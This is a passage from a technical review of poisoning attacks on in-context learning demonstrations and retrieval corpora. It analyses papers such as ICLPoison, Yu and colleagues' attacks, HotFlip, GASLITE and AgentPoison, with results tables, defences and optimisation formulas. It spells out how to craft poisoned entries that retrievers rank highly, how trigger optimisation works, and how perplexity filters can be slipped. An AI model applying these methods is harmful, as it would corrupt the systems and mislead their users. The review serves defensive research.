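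All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, but did not repeat ICLPoison. They edited film reviews to change the sentiment, for instance by adding a negation, and updated the labels to match. They did not optimise the edits against a model. With all 32 demonstrations in each prompt edited, Llama-2-7B fell from 100.0% to 56.9% and Llama-3.1-8B from 98.9% to 66.0%. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models stayed above 99%, while the smallest Gemma-4 fell to 83.2%.

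The result is some evidence that large recent models are less easily misled by strange but correct demonstrations. The models might still be vulnerable to edits that an attacker has optimised, which Qiu and colleagues did not test.

*From Theory to Practice* (Jhuma and Faisal, 2025) builds on ICLPoison but adds no usable evidence. Jhuma and Faisal randomly inserted synonyms and negations into labelled tweets about a respiratory virus. They report that 67% of the predicted labels changed, yet accuracy rose from 33.4% to 36.9%, and that a placeholder function simulated the model's predictions. The figures look like chance, because two sets of random guesses among three labels would differ in about 67% of cases, and each would be right about 33% of the time.

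### Accuracy below chance

The 18.5% accuracy on SST2 is hard to explain. With two labels, a model that had no information about the query should still be right about half the time. Llama2-7B may have given the opposite label for 81.5% of the reviews, or it may often have produced text that was neither "positive" nor "negative", which the scoring counted as wrong.

Neither version of the paper settles this. He et al. say only that they used each model's default way of generating text, which would normally allow any word as an answer.

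It would be surprising if the model consistently reversed the labels, because the attack pushes hidden states in no particular direction and the demonstrations keep their original labels. Reversal would also be easy to undo, since an operator who swapped every answer on SST2 would get 81.5% right. Answers outside the label set would better explain the results. With synonym edits, accuracy is between 11.9% and 18.5% on all five datasets, although random guessing would give 50% on some and 25% on others. If Llama2-7B guessed at random whenever it gave a valid label, about 63% of its answers on SST2 were invalid.

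However, He and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general preference for certain labels, and accuracy was still only 19.2%. Calibration usually picks the permitted label with the highest corrected probability, so the answer is always a valid label. If they used it this way, most of the answers must have been reversed.

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues allowed only valid labels, and no model they tested on ordinary reviews fell below 50% accuracy. When they also edited the queries, accuracy fell far below chance, to 15.8% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Systematic reversal is therefore possible, but in that case the queries themselves were misleading, and ICLPoison does not change the queries.

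The difference matters to anyone running such a system because a program can easily reject an answer that isn't on the list of labels, whereas a reversed label looks like any other. Until someone publishes the raw answers, the 18.5% is good evidence that the attack disrupts the task, but only weak evidence that it makes a model output the wrong sentiment.

### A partly poisoned pool

An attacker will rarely control the whole pool, so He and colleagues also mixed poisoned and clean entries, again with Llama2-7B on SST2, where clean accuracy is 88.6%. Two columns below are calculated from the published figures. The second column gives the share of five-demonstration prompts that contain at least one poisoned entry, and the last divides the loss of accuracy by that share, assuming that prompts without poison perform as well as before.

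| Poison rate | Prompts with poison | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix | Average loss in prompts with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 75.6% | 77.5% | 73.2% | 27–38 points |
| 20% | 67% | 67.1% | 70.8% | 65.9% | 26–34 points |
| 50% | 97% | 46.3% | 50.1% | 43.5% | 40–47 points |
| 100% | 100% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% | 62–70 points |

Poisoning 10% of the pool lowers accuracy by 11 to 15 points, while giving random labels to the same share lowers it by half a point.

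The losses are smaller in the preprint than in the published version. He and colleagues report there a fall of over 7% at a 10% poison rate and 15% at 20%, which works out to about 17 and 22 points in the prompts that contain poison. Both versions give the same results for a fully poisoned pool. The preprint describes editing a random subset of the pool, while the published version describes mixing poisoned data with clean data, but this difference alone shouldn't change the outcome much.

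The two sets of figures imply different effects for a single poisoned demonstration. In the preprint, the loss is roughly proportional to the poison rate, as if each of five poisoned demonstrations contributed a fifth of the total loss, or about 14 points. The published losses are too large for that. At a 10% poison rate, four in five of the affected prompts contain exactly one poisoned demonstration. Even if every prompt with two or more suffered the full 70-point loss from synonym edits, one poisoned demonstration among five would have to cause a loss of about 22 points to produce the published average.

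For comparison, Llama-2-7B lost only 1.5 points when Qiu and colleagues edited eight of its 32 demonstrations. Optimised edits may be much more harmful than ordinary ones, but the models, prompts and scoring also differed.

The partial-poisoning figures may be noisy, too. For suffix edits, the average loss in affected prompts is 38 points at a 10% poison rate and 34 at 20%, although more poison should not reduce the loss. The paper's description fits either a new random draw for each query or one draw per run. With one draw per run, only about two of the five runs at the 10% rate would be expected to contain any poison, so the average would depend heavily on chance.

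Even by the published figures, the attack requires many poisoned entries. A tenth of the SST2 pool is about 6,700 examples. If one poisoned demonstration in the prompt lowers accuracy by 22 to 32 points, an attacker needs roughly 400 to 600 synonym-edited entries to lower overall accuracy by one point, and ten entries would lower it by about 0.02 points. Attacking stronger models takes even more entries. With the whole pool poisoned, synonym edits reduced GPT-4's accuracy on SST2 by 13.6 points. If that loss shrank in the same proportion as Llama2-7B's, a 10% poison rate would lower GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.5 points.

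### Detection

An attack that needs hundreds or thousands of entries gives an operator many chances to notice it. The attacker leaves the labels unchanged, so checking them would reveal little. He and colleagues therefore tested defences based on the text.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The paper reports it as the average negative log-probability per token, so higher scores mean more unexpected text. Under Llama2-7B, clean film reviews averaged 5.48, synonym edits 6.66, character edits 7.45 and suffixes 7.75. The paper does not test a filter with a cutoff, and how well one would work depends on how much the scores overlap. It gives the clean score as 5.48 ± 1.16 and calls 1.16 a standard error, but the size of that number suggests that it is the standard deviation across individual reviews. If so, and if the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff at 6.66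 would catch about half of the synonym edits and discard about 15% of the clean reviews. A cutoff at 7.75 would catch about half of the suffixes and discard only 2% or 3% of the clean reviews. Filtering should work better on the news items, because their clean scores vary less.

Grammar checkers also had trouble detecting synonym edits. Grammarly's error rate was 4.89 for clean text and 5.04 for synonym edits, but 10.31 for character edits and 11.97 for suffixes. An automatic typo corrector raised accuracy under synonym edits only from 18.5% to 23.7%.

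Paraphrasing helped more. He and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the poisoned inputs before Llama2-7B saw them.

| SST2 pool | Accuracy before rewriting | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| Suffix | 20.4% | 80.2% |
| Characters | 26.8% | 60.2% |
| Synonyms | 18.5% | 52.1% |

Rewriting removed almost all the damage from suffixes, but it lowered accuracy on a clean pool by 5.5 points. He and colleagues conclude that rewriting largely preserves the effect of synonym edits, although it recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The attacker's choice of words is part of what survives. In one of their examples, GPT-4 restructured a sentence about oil prices but kept the phrase "coarse oil".

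## Retrieved and random demonstrations compared under attack

The retrieval test by He and colleagues used a fully poisoned pool, so it did not show whether retrieval helps an attacker. In 2024, Yu and colleagues compared retrieved and random demonstrations by giving Llama-2-7B eight per prompt, chosen either at random or by one of three retrievers: BM25, Sentence-BERT, and Instructor (an embedding model trained on 330 tasks). They also tested kNN-ICL, in which stored examples vote on the answer.

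Of the six datasets, SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, and CR contains customer reviews. The task in RTE and MNLI is to decide whether one statement follows from another, and in TREC it is to classify questions by the type of answer expected. TREC has six labels, MNLI has three, and the others have two.

### Seven attacks

Three of the attacks edit only the query, using typos, near-synonyms or replacement words from another language model. The other four tamper with demonstrations:

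- The perturbation attack, adapted from Wang and colleagues, changes words or characters in the demonstrations' inputs and keeps their labels.
- The label swap gives demonstrations false labels, one at a time, until the answer changes or the attack reaches a limit.
- The restricted label swap must leave the prompt with the same number of each label as before. In the published example, one "true" becomes "false" and one "false" becomes "true".
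- The irrelevant-text attack replaces half of the pool with sentences from unrelated news.

The table shows the average over the six datasets. ASR here is the share of clean accuracy that the attack destroys.

| | Random | BM25 | Sentence-BERT | Instructor | kNN-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.9% | 81.4% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 80.0% |
| ASR, edited query (mean of three attacks) | 59.0% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
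| ASR, perturbed demonstrations | 24.1% | 27.7% | 31.5% | 31.3% | 77.2% |
| ASR, swapped labels | 88.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 65.2% |
| ASR, restricted label swap | 59.8% | 53.0% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 61.4% |
| ASR, half the pool irrelevant | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

Retrieval reduced the damage from edited queries by four to five points. Yu and colleagues suggest that closely related demonstrations give the model context that makes up for the edits.

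The result reversed when the demonstrations were perturbed, with all three retrievers doing worse than random selection on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, SST-2, the attack success rate was 33.6% for random selection and 26% to 28% for retrieval.

Many of the other differences are small compared with the noise. Random selection used three seeds, and its results varied widely. On customer reviews, for example, its accuracy after the restricted swap was 20.2% ± 16.5 points. RTE has only 277 test questions, so one percentage point is about three questions.

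The size of the losses also depends on how much an attack may change the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues capped perturbations at 15% and, on RTE and MNLI, edited only the shorter of the two statements. Wang and colleagues used a looser limit, a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each edited demonstration and the original. With eight random demonstrations, their attack removed all of LLaMA-7B's accuracy on RTE and 56% of it on SST-2, while Yu and colleagues' version removed 14% and 34% of Llama-2-7B's. The 24.1% in the table is therefore a poor guide to how much harm perturbed demonstrations can do, although the comparison between selectors still holds for the limit used there.

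### What happens after selection

The appendix to the 2024 paper shows that the perturbation attack and both label-swapping attacks start from a finished prompt. The label-swapping search first replaces each label with a meaningless word to see how much the model's output changes, then tries false labels on the most influential demonstrations first. This requires the query, its correct answer and the chosen demonstrations. The perturbation attack searches the same prompt for words to edit. Neither procedure retrieves demonstrations a second time.

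These attacks therefore assume that poisoned examples are selected, and measure only how much a model relies on them. Research on poisoned passages suggests that how readily retrievers select them varies greatly. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that attackers who could inspect the retriever succeeded 89–99% of the time against Contriever and never against GTE. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found adversarial passages in the top ten results for more than 97% of HotpotQA questions with every retriever tested.

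The measured ASR on SST-2 is similar for random selection (92%) and retrieval (over 99%), but for an attacker who can write only to the pool, the attack is practical only against retrieval. Suppose the attacker knows one query and the retriever. Relabelling the top eight entries for that query doesn't change their ranking, so the attacker could reproduce the label swap exactly by changing at most eight of SST-2's 67,348 entries, or 0.012% of the pool. If the system instead draws demonstrations at random for each query, at least one of those eight entries will appear in only about 0.1% of prompts.

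Perturbed text is harder to use in a poisoned pool, because editing an input also changes its similarity to the query. Under BM25, removing a word that an entry shares with the query could push the entry out of the top eight. Yu and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

A single poisoned pool could not reach these success rates on every query either, because the search chooses labels separately for each query. The same review may need a false label to cause an error on one query and its true label to cause an error on another. Wang and colleagues' transferable attack avoids this problem when every query gets the same demonstrations. It edits one set of demonstrations using a small sample of queries, and it flipped 72.3% of correct answers on unseen queries from DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset. Retrieval complicates this approach because the set changes from query to query.

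### Why the restricted swap favours retrieval

Retrieval's advantage under the restricted label swap comes almost entirely from TREC, the dataset of question types.

| ASR, restricted label swap | Random | BM25 | Sentence-BERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 40.6% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Average of the other five datasets | 63.7% | 61.7% | 63.5% | 67.0% |

The 63.7% uses the appendix's accuracy for customer reviews, because the main results misprint that one figure.

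The restriction probably explains the exception. If a query asks where something is, the eight most similar questions may all have the label "location", and exchanging labels among them changes nothing. Eight random questions usually include several types, so exchanging their labels can make some of them wrong. Similar film reviews can easily have opposite sentiments, so retrieval offers less protection there. The paper does not report the mix of labels in its prompts, which would be needed to confirm this explanation.

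On TREC, retrieval also has a lower ASR than random selection when the attack can swap labels freely (45–56% versus 66%). Demonstrations that all share a label don't block this attack, but with six labels to choose from, a model may be less likely to choose the wrong one. On the other five datasets, the free swap has an average ASR of 93% with random selection and 98–99% with retrieval.

An attacker who writes to a pool doesn't need to keep the mix of labels constant unless someone is checking it for changes. The low restricted-swap figures on TREC are therefore weak evidence that retrieval protects against false labels.

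### Do models rely too much on retrieved examples?

Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieval can make models rely too much on their demonstrations, but their results give this limited support. Averaged over the perturbation attack and the two label swaps, the ASR is 57.6% for random selection and 57.1–59.1% for the three retrievers. The clearest evidence is the perturbation attack, which left average accuracy at 60.7% with random demonstrations and about 57–60% with retrieved ones, eliminating retrieval's initial advantage.

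A reader who follows false labels is also partly doing the task as the demonstrations present it. Yu and colleagues gave students 100 RTE examples. The students answered 63% correctly when the demonstrations had swapped labels, compared with a reference accuracy of 88% on unaltered examples.

A more direct test changes labels without searching for the most harmful combination. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, ran this test on three review datasets with GPT-J (6 billion parameters). Random labels worked about as well as correct ones when demonstrations were chosen at random, but much worse when the demonstrations were those nearest to the query. They call this the copying effect, because the model tends to repeat the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the query.

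They also put an exact copy of the query among the demonstrations with a false label. GPT-J repeated the false label 74% of the time, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX did so 82% of the time. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J labelled about 84% of the same customer reviews correctly, so it would have given the false label only about 16% of the time. One close match can therefore have a large effect, although an exact copy is the most favourable case for an attacker.

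*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that when the demonstrations were similar to the query, random labels significantly lowered accuracy on almost all datasets tested.

In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a poisoned pool by corrupting a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers before selection. Random corruption gives an expected amplification ratio of 1 under either selector, so any difference in relative loss mainly reflects how the model uses the examples. On two classification datasets, SST-2 and AG News, wrong labels barely hurt GPT-Neo-2.7B with random selection but significantly hurt it with nearest-neighbour retrieval.

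The difference was smaller when Llama-2-7B-Chat had to write an answer instead of choosing a label. These averages over six question-answering, reading and code-writing tasks show the share of outputs that exactly matched the correct answer. An "irrelevant" answer is unrelated to the input, while a "plausible" one is related but wrong.

| Answers in the pool | Random | Nearest | Relative loss, random | Relative loss, nearest |
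|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 35.9% | 42.6% | | |
| 20% irrelevant | 30.6% | 33.8% | 15% | 21% |
| 60% irrelevant | 14.4% | 15.4% | 60% | 64% |
| 60% plausible but wrong | 27.3% | 30.1% | 24% | 29% |

Retrieval lost a larger share of its accuracy but still had the higher average in every row. Much of its extra loss came from GeoQuery, one of the code-writing tasks. With 20% irrelevant answers, GeoQuery accuracy fell from 44% to 27% with retrieval and from 28% to 23% with random selection. Random errors in the pool are therefore not a strong reason to give up retrieval for these writing tasks. A deliberate attacker could do more harm by corrupting the entries most likely to be retrieved.

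Careful selection does not always make labels matter more. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) chose demonstrations using gradient estimates and compared correct, model-generated and random labels. DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored about 89.5% on SST-2 and 74.2% on customer reviews with each type of label. This could mean copying depends on how close a demonstration is to the query and not just on how useful it is, but the models and tasks also differ from those in the other experiments.

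The answering model matters too. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on invented words. Each prompt defined endings for words such as "big", "small", "one" and "many", and showed three of the four possible combinations before a query asked for the fourth. A model could combine the two correct endings or copy the nearest example, which had one ending wrong for the query.

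Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. All the demonstrations were correct and the prompt stated the rules, so the test doesn't measure resistance to poisoning. But it does suggest that newer models may not all copy as strongly as GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

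Together, these experiments support a narrower version of Yu and colleagues' conclusion. A similar demonstration with a false label can mislead some models more than a dissimilar one, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and how close the match is.

### Irrelevant text in half the pool

Only the irrelevant-text attack changes the pool before selection. It replaces entries with news sentences of about the same length, extending an experiment from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Yu and colleagues do not report how many of these sentences reached the prompts, so the amplification ratio is unknown.

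A random draw would put about four irrelevant entries into a prompt of eight. Retrieval should usually select fewer, but it can still select some. In the published example, one demonstration retrieved for a query about mad cow disease comes from a news item about a motorcyclist who hit a cow.

Retrieval's slightly higher ASR might therefore have little to do with news text in the prompt. Replacing half of the pool also removes half of the genuine entries, including some of the closest matches, which harms retrieval more than random selection. Even then, average accuracy was slightly higher with retrieval (77.5–78.3%) than with random selection (76.9%).

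The attack is crude. Its entries are designed only to be off topic, and replacing half of a pool requires extensive write access. The small losses show that Llama-2-7B can tolerate a lot of irrelevant text on these tasks, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a few entries written to match a query.

### The fragility of kNN-ICL

Perturbed demonstrations destroyed 77.2% of kNN-ICL's accuracy on average, compared with 24–32% for the other methods. On RTE, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 2.7%.

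Yu and colleagues argue that editing a demonstration shifts the output distributions that kNN-ICL compares and so changes which neighbours vote.

However, this doesn't fully explain the size of the loss, because the vote has a weight of only 0.2 and cannot overturn a confident prediction. On two-label tasks, kNN-ICL uses two demonstrations in its prompt. With two random demonstrations and no vote, the perturbation attack removed only about 18% of accuracy on average across the six datasets.

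The weighting may differ from its description, because the printed formula leaves it unclear whether the system averages the neighbours' votes or adds them. With eight demonstrations, four neighbours vote. If the system adds their votes, a unanimous vote has a total weight of 0.8, the same as a completely certain model. The vote could also outweigh the model's prediction if the model put most of its probability on words that are not labels.

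Some of the kNN-ICL results also look like errors. On customer reviews, the appendix lists the same accuracy, 29.4%, for all three query attacks and again with 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. These entries do not match the main results. The evidence that kNN-ICL is vulnerable to perturbed demonstrations is more consistent, since accuracy in the appendix is below 30% on every dataset, but the exact figure of 77.2% may be unreliable.

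kNN-ICL did better than the other methods when the attack swapped labels freely. Its ASR was 65.2%, compared with about 89–91%. The stored examples may help here, if their votes still carry correct labels. An attacker who could relabel the stored examples as well would remove that protection.

### Transfer to other models

Yu and colleagues also tested attacks crafted on a surrogate model, using RTE and retrieved demonstrations. Most attacks made for one model had an ASR of 15–40% on other models of similar size, but perturbed demonstrations did not transfer. Perturbing demonstrations, the attack against which random selection was most clearly more robust than retrieval, therefore seems to depend on access to the target model.

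In He and colleagues' results, by contrast, edited demonstrations also harmed models other than the one used to craft them. Their attack disturbs hidden states in general, while the perturbation attack searches for edits that change one model's answer to one query, so it may find weaknesses that other models do not share.

Label swaps transferred better, although they were less effective against instruction-tuned models such as Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Larger size gave some protection, with ASR averaging six points lower on Llama-2-70B than on Llama-2-13B. Mixtral, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, was no more robust than the smaller Mistral model and sometimes less so.

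When Yu and colleagues attacked four other models directly, most attacks still worked. Vicuna-7B was especially sensitive to perturbed demonstrations but almost unaffected by irrelevant text. Gemma-7B was especially sensitive to altered context and labels. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current models may respond differently.

### DARD and near-duplicates

Yu and colleagues also used the pool as a defence. In their method, Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences (DARD), the defender attacks genuine examples, keeps the altered versions that fool the model, and adds them to the pool with their correct labels. When someone attacks a query, the model then sees similar distortions in its demonstrations. DARD requires no training of the answering model.

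DARD protects against edited queries, not poisoned entries. The table shows the average ASR of the three query attacks on RTE.

| Retriever | Without DARD | With DARD |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| Sentence-BERT | 88.2% | 58.5% |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% |

The paper reports that DARD reduced ASR by about 15 points, but this figure compares Sentence-BERT with DARD to BM25 without it. Compared with undefended Sentence-BERT, the reduction was almost 30 points. The resulting ASR was slightly lower than the 60.5% for adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on perturbed examples. Clean accuracy changed by no more than three points for any retriever. But even the best version answered only about 31% of the attacked queries correctly, up from 9%.

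The defence may also work less well on new queries. Yu and colleagues started with the examples that their retriever selected for the test questions, so the perturbed entries were concentrated among those used in the test. An operator who doesn't know future queries would have to perturb much more of the pool to get the same coverage.

It is also unclear how much DARD enlarged the pool, because the paper's figures for RTE conflict. It describes 872 test questions, 7,293 distinct retrieved examples and 16,206 successful perturbations, but elsewhere lists only 277 test questions and 2,489 pool entries. The SST-2 test set has 872 examples.

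*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies a related idea to models that make predictions from tables, improving robustness by changing only the data in the context.

DARD allows an original example and its perturbed versions to fill only one place in a prompt between them. Without this rule, most of the retrieved demonstrations were variants of the same examples, and both accuracy and robustness fell even though the variants' labels were correct. Yu and colleagues don't report the size of the drop. The result matters for poisoning because it is direct evidence that near-duplicate demonstrations, not just passages, can crowd out other entries under plain similarity ranking.

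An attacker could exploit the same tendency by adding several falsely labeled near-copies of a useful match. If the rule applied to them, five near-copies would fill only one of the eight places instead of five. But DARD has a record of which variants belong together because it created them. An operator would have no such record for an attacker's entries and would have to group them by similarity, using a chosen cutoff. A strict cutoff would miss paraphrases, while a loose one would discard useful examples.

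DARD may also make some poisoned entries harder to spot, because it fills the pool with the kinds of typos and odd word choices that a perplexity filter uses to find tampered text. An operator using both DARD and the filter would need to track which unusual entries DARD had added.

Gao and colleagues propose local perplexity ranking, a defence that looks for false answers by comparing each selected example with its four nearest neighbours in the pool. It uses the model to measure how unlikely each input and answer are together, and replaces a suspicious example with a nearby one that looks more normal. When 60% of answers were irrelevant, this raised the six-task average for nearest-neighbour retrieval from 15.4% to 26.9%. With a clean pool, the average fell only from 42.6% to 42.2%.

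The method assumes that most answers are correct. When 90% of the answers were irrelevant, it improved nearest-neighbour retrieval by less than one point on average across four tasks. An attacker could create the same problem in one small part of an otherwise clean pool by adding five nearly identical poisoned entries. Each entry's four nearest neighbours would probably be the other four, so the method would compare poisoned entries only with one another and replace one with another.

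## Writing entries that the retriever will return

An attacker who knows the wording of a query can make a poisoned entry rank highly by copying that wording into it. An attacker who doesn't know the wording has to find text whose embedding is close to those of many likely queries. If the attacker can also get a phrase into users' queries, the phrase can bring the embeddings of those queries closer to those of the poisoned entries.

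### Copying an expected query

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) open each malicious passage with the exact text of the target question and follow it with a false statement about the answer. They assume that nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself, so the attacker needs no access to the retriever. In tests on three databases, with one malicious passage per question, the passage reached the top five for 98–100% of questions, and the answering models gave the false answer to 84–98% of all questions. Having a model paraphrase each question before retrieval did little to stop the attack, and on Natural Questions the passage still reached the top five 98–99% of the time.

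Ben-Tov and Sharif had less success when they added copies of the query to an unrelated toxic statement. Depending on the retriever, the passage reached the top ten for 31–96% of queries and ranked first for 6–84%. The ANCE retriever returned the malicious passage for nearly every question in Zhang and colleagues' test but for only 31% of queries in Ben-Tov and Sharif's. The databases differed, but the off-topic statement probably also pulled the passage's embedding away from the query.

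Demonstrations can avoid this problem if the retriever embeds only their inputs. If the same encoder embeds queries and stored inputs, an exact copy of the query has a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible value, so an attacker who knows the query gains nothing by optimising the input. The problem returns if the system embeds the input and the answer together.

Some retrievers compare vectors by dot product instead, which also rewards length:

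$$e_q \cdot e_p = \|e_q\| \, \|e_p\| \cos\theta$$

With these retrievers, a text with an unusually long vector can outrank even an exact copy of the query.

### Searching for text close to many queries

To serve many queries with one entry, the attacker has to find words whose embedding points towards the average query. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, adapted HotFlip, a method that uses gradients to choose token changes. They start from a random passage, pick one position in it, and score every token t′ in the vocabulary as a replacement for the current token t:

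$$\text{score}(t') = e_{t'} \cdot \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \nabla_{e_t}\, \text{sim}(q, a)$$

Here a is the passage, Q is a sample of queries, and e_t is the retriever's vector for the token. The gradient gives the direction to move that vector to make the passage more similar to the queries, and tokens whose vectors point that way score highest. The calculation takes little compute, so the search can repeat it 5,000 times on a passage of 50 tokens. To write several passages, Zhong and colleagues cluster the queries and aim one passage at each cluster.

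The malicious passages were written using training questions and tested on unseen questions. The table shows the share of Natural Questions test questions for which at least one malicious passage reached the top 20 results.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (unsupervised) | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS-MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
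| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Fifty passages are about 0.002% of this database. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions against every retriever in the table.

Contriever was originally trained on unlabelled text, unlike the supervised retrievers, which learned from questions paired with relevant passages. Fine-tuning Contriever on such pairs cut the success rate of a single-passage attack from 84% to 0.5%, but an attacker can overcome much of this benefit by adding more passages.

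Contriever is vulnerable to poisoned passages partly because it scores similarity by dot product. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that passages crafted against dot-product retrievers had unusually long vectors, and that the attack worked better on models where the vectors grew longer. But Zhong and colleagues also used the dot product with DPR and ANCE, and those models resisted the attack much better. Ben-Tov and Sharif do not determine why some models allow such long vectors and others prevent them.

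Passages written for one set of questions can also be retrieved for very different ones. Zhong and colleagues put 50 passages based on Natural Questions into other collections, where at least one reached the top 20 for 94% of finance questions, 97% of Quora questions and 70% of queries in a collection of arguments. They tested only the unsupervised Contriever, so the result doesn't show that attacks on supervised retrievers generalise as well.

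The passages rarely worked on a different retriever. Success was below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, and passages did not transfer between model families. Passages written for Contriever never succeeded against BM25. Attacking BM25 directly also failed, because the search produced passages that repeated a single word.

Zhong and colleagues tested only passages, and their results would carry over only imperfectly to demonstrations. When they required each passage to open with a fixed false message, attack success against Contriever fell from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten. A demonstration avoids this drop if the retriever reads only its input.

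The short length of many demonstrations, such as film reviews, may offer little protection against poisoning. Against the fine-tuned Contriever, 50 passages of ten tokens each succeeded on 63.5% of questions, compared with about 80% for passages of 20 tokens or more.

When Zhang and colleagues optimised passages purely for similarity to one question, the retriever returned them for 99–100% of questions, but the models gave the attacker's answer to only 1–10%. The low rate is weak evidence about demonstrations, because those passages contained no answer, while a demonstration with a meaningless input would still carry its false label.

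### Stronger searches and newer retrievers

Zhong and colleagues' search optimises a list of tokens, but an attacker can add only text to a collection. When the retriever splits that text into tokens again, it may get a different list. Partly for this reason, the method sometimes did worse than copying in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests with known queries. With the E5 retriever, it reached the top ten for 35% of queries, while copying did so for 59%.

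Ben-Tov and Sharif's search, GASLITE, discards candidates whose tokens change when converted to text and back. It also changes several tokens per step and averages the gradient over random variants of the text. Removing any one of these features lowered success by 5–16%.

To measure how much GASLITE could improve, "GASLITEing the Retrieval" simulated a perfect attack by inserting the ideal vectors directly, without finding text for them. For queries about one concept, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated attack's success. A better method of finding text would therefore add little for these queries, unless the attacker also chose better target vectors or added more passages.

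*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* used HotFlip against newer retrievers, many of them built on large language models. The attacker, who could inspect the retriever, inserted 50 documents and succeeded if at least one of them ranked in the top 20 for an unseen query.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
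| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Larger retrievers also seemed harder to attack. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 25.1% with the smallest Qwen3 retriever to 11.0% with the largest. Documents written for one retriever succeeded less than 1% of the time against another, for every pair tested.

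These results may overstate the robustness of the newer models. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of search, compared 14 methods for making language models comply with harmful requests, and HotFlip performed worst by a clear margin. The ranking was largely the same in attacks on four embedding models.

GASLITE also worked against three newer retrievers, including the smallest Qwen3 model, reaching the top ten for every known query on all three. For queries about one concept, the Qwen3 model was about as vulnerable as the average older retriever. These queries are easier to target than general questions, so the results don't contradict the table, but the table's low rates may partly reflect a weak search.

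Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested their passages in Open WebUI, a chat application that answers questions from a user's documents. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted ten passages that described the main character negatively, which they had written earlier using queries from MS-MARCO. At least one passage reached the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions, and 35% of the answers became negative. The same description without the optimised text reached the top three for only 5% of the questions and changed no answers. The passages worked even though the application split the books into chunks and sometimes joined malicious text to genuine text.

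In another test, ten passages for an invented phone brand competed with 200 promotional texts for real brands. The invented brand's passages reached the top ten for 76% of unseen shopping queries, so genuine entries on the same subject don't necessarily keep poisoned ones out.

Filters can catch the optimised text, which usually reads like nonsense. Ben-Tov and Sharif set a perplexity filter just loose enough to keep every genuine passage, and it worked well against the basic attack. It was much less effective after they shortened the optimised text to ten tokens or made the search favour fluent wording. Removing passages with unusually long vectors was a better defence for a dot-product retriever. Even when the attack was adapted to keep the vectors short, its passages reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries.

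### AgentPoison moves the query as well

AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions with tools. Many agents store past queries with their solutions and retrieve similar ones as demonstrations. The retriever compares the new query only with the stored queries. AgentPoison therefore tests demonstration pools more directly than attacks on passage search do.

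Each poisoned entry consists of an ordinary query with a trigger inserted and a solution containing the action that the attacker wants. The user's query must contain the same trigger. The search looks for a trigger x_t that solves

$$\min_{x_t}\; \mathcal{L}_{uni} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{cpt} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{tar} \le \eta_{tar},\;\; \mathcal{L}_{coh} \le \eta_{coh}$$

where λ is a weight and each η is a limit. The four terms are:

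- **Uniqueness** (uni) is minus the average distance between triggered queries and the centres of clusters of genuine stored queries. Minimising it moves triggered queries away from genuine entries.
- **Compactness** (cpt) is the average distance between triggered queries and their own centre. Minimising it brings them together.
- **Target** (tar) is minus the model's average probability of choosing the attacker's action when it sees the retrieved demonstrations.
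- **Coherence** (coh) is the triggered query's perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model.

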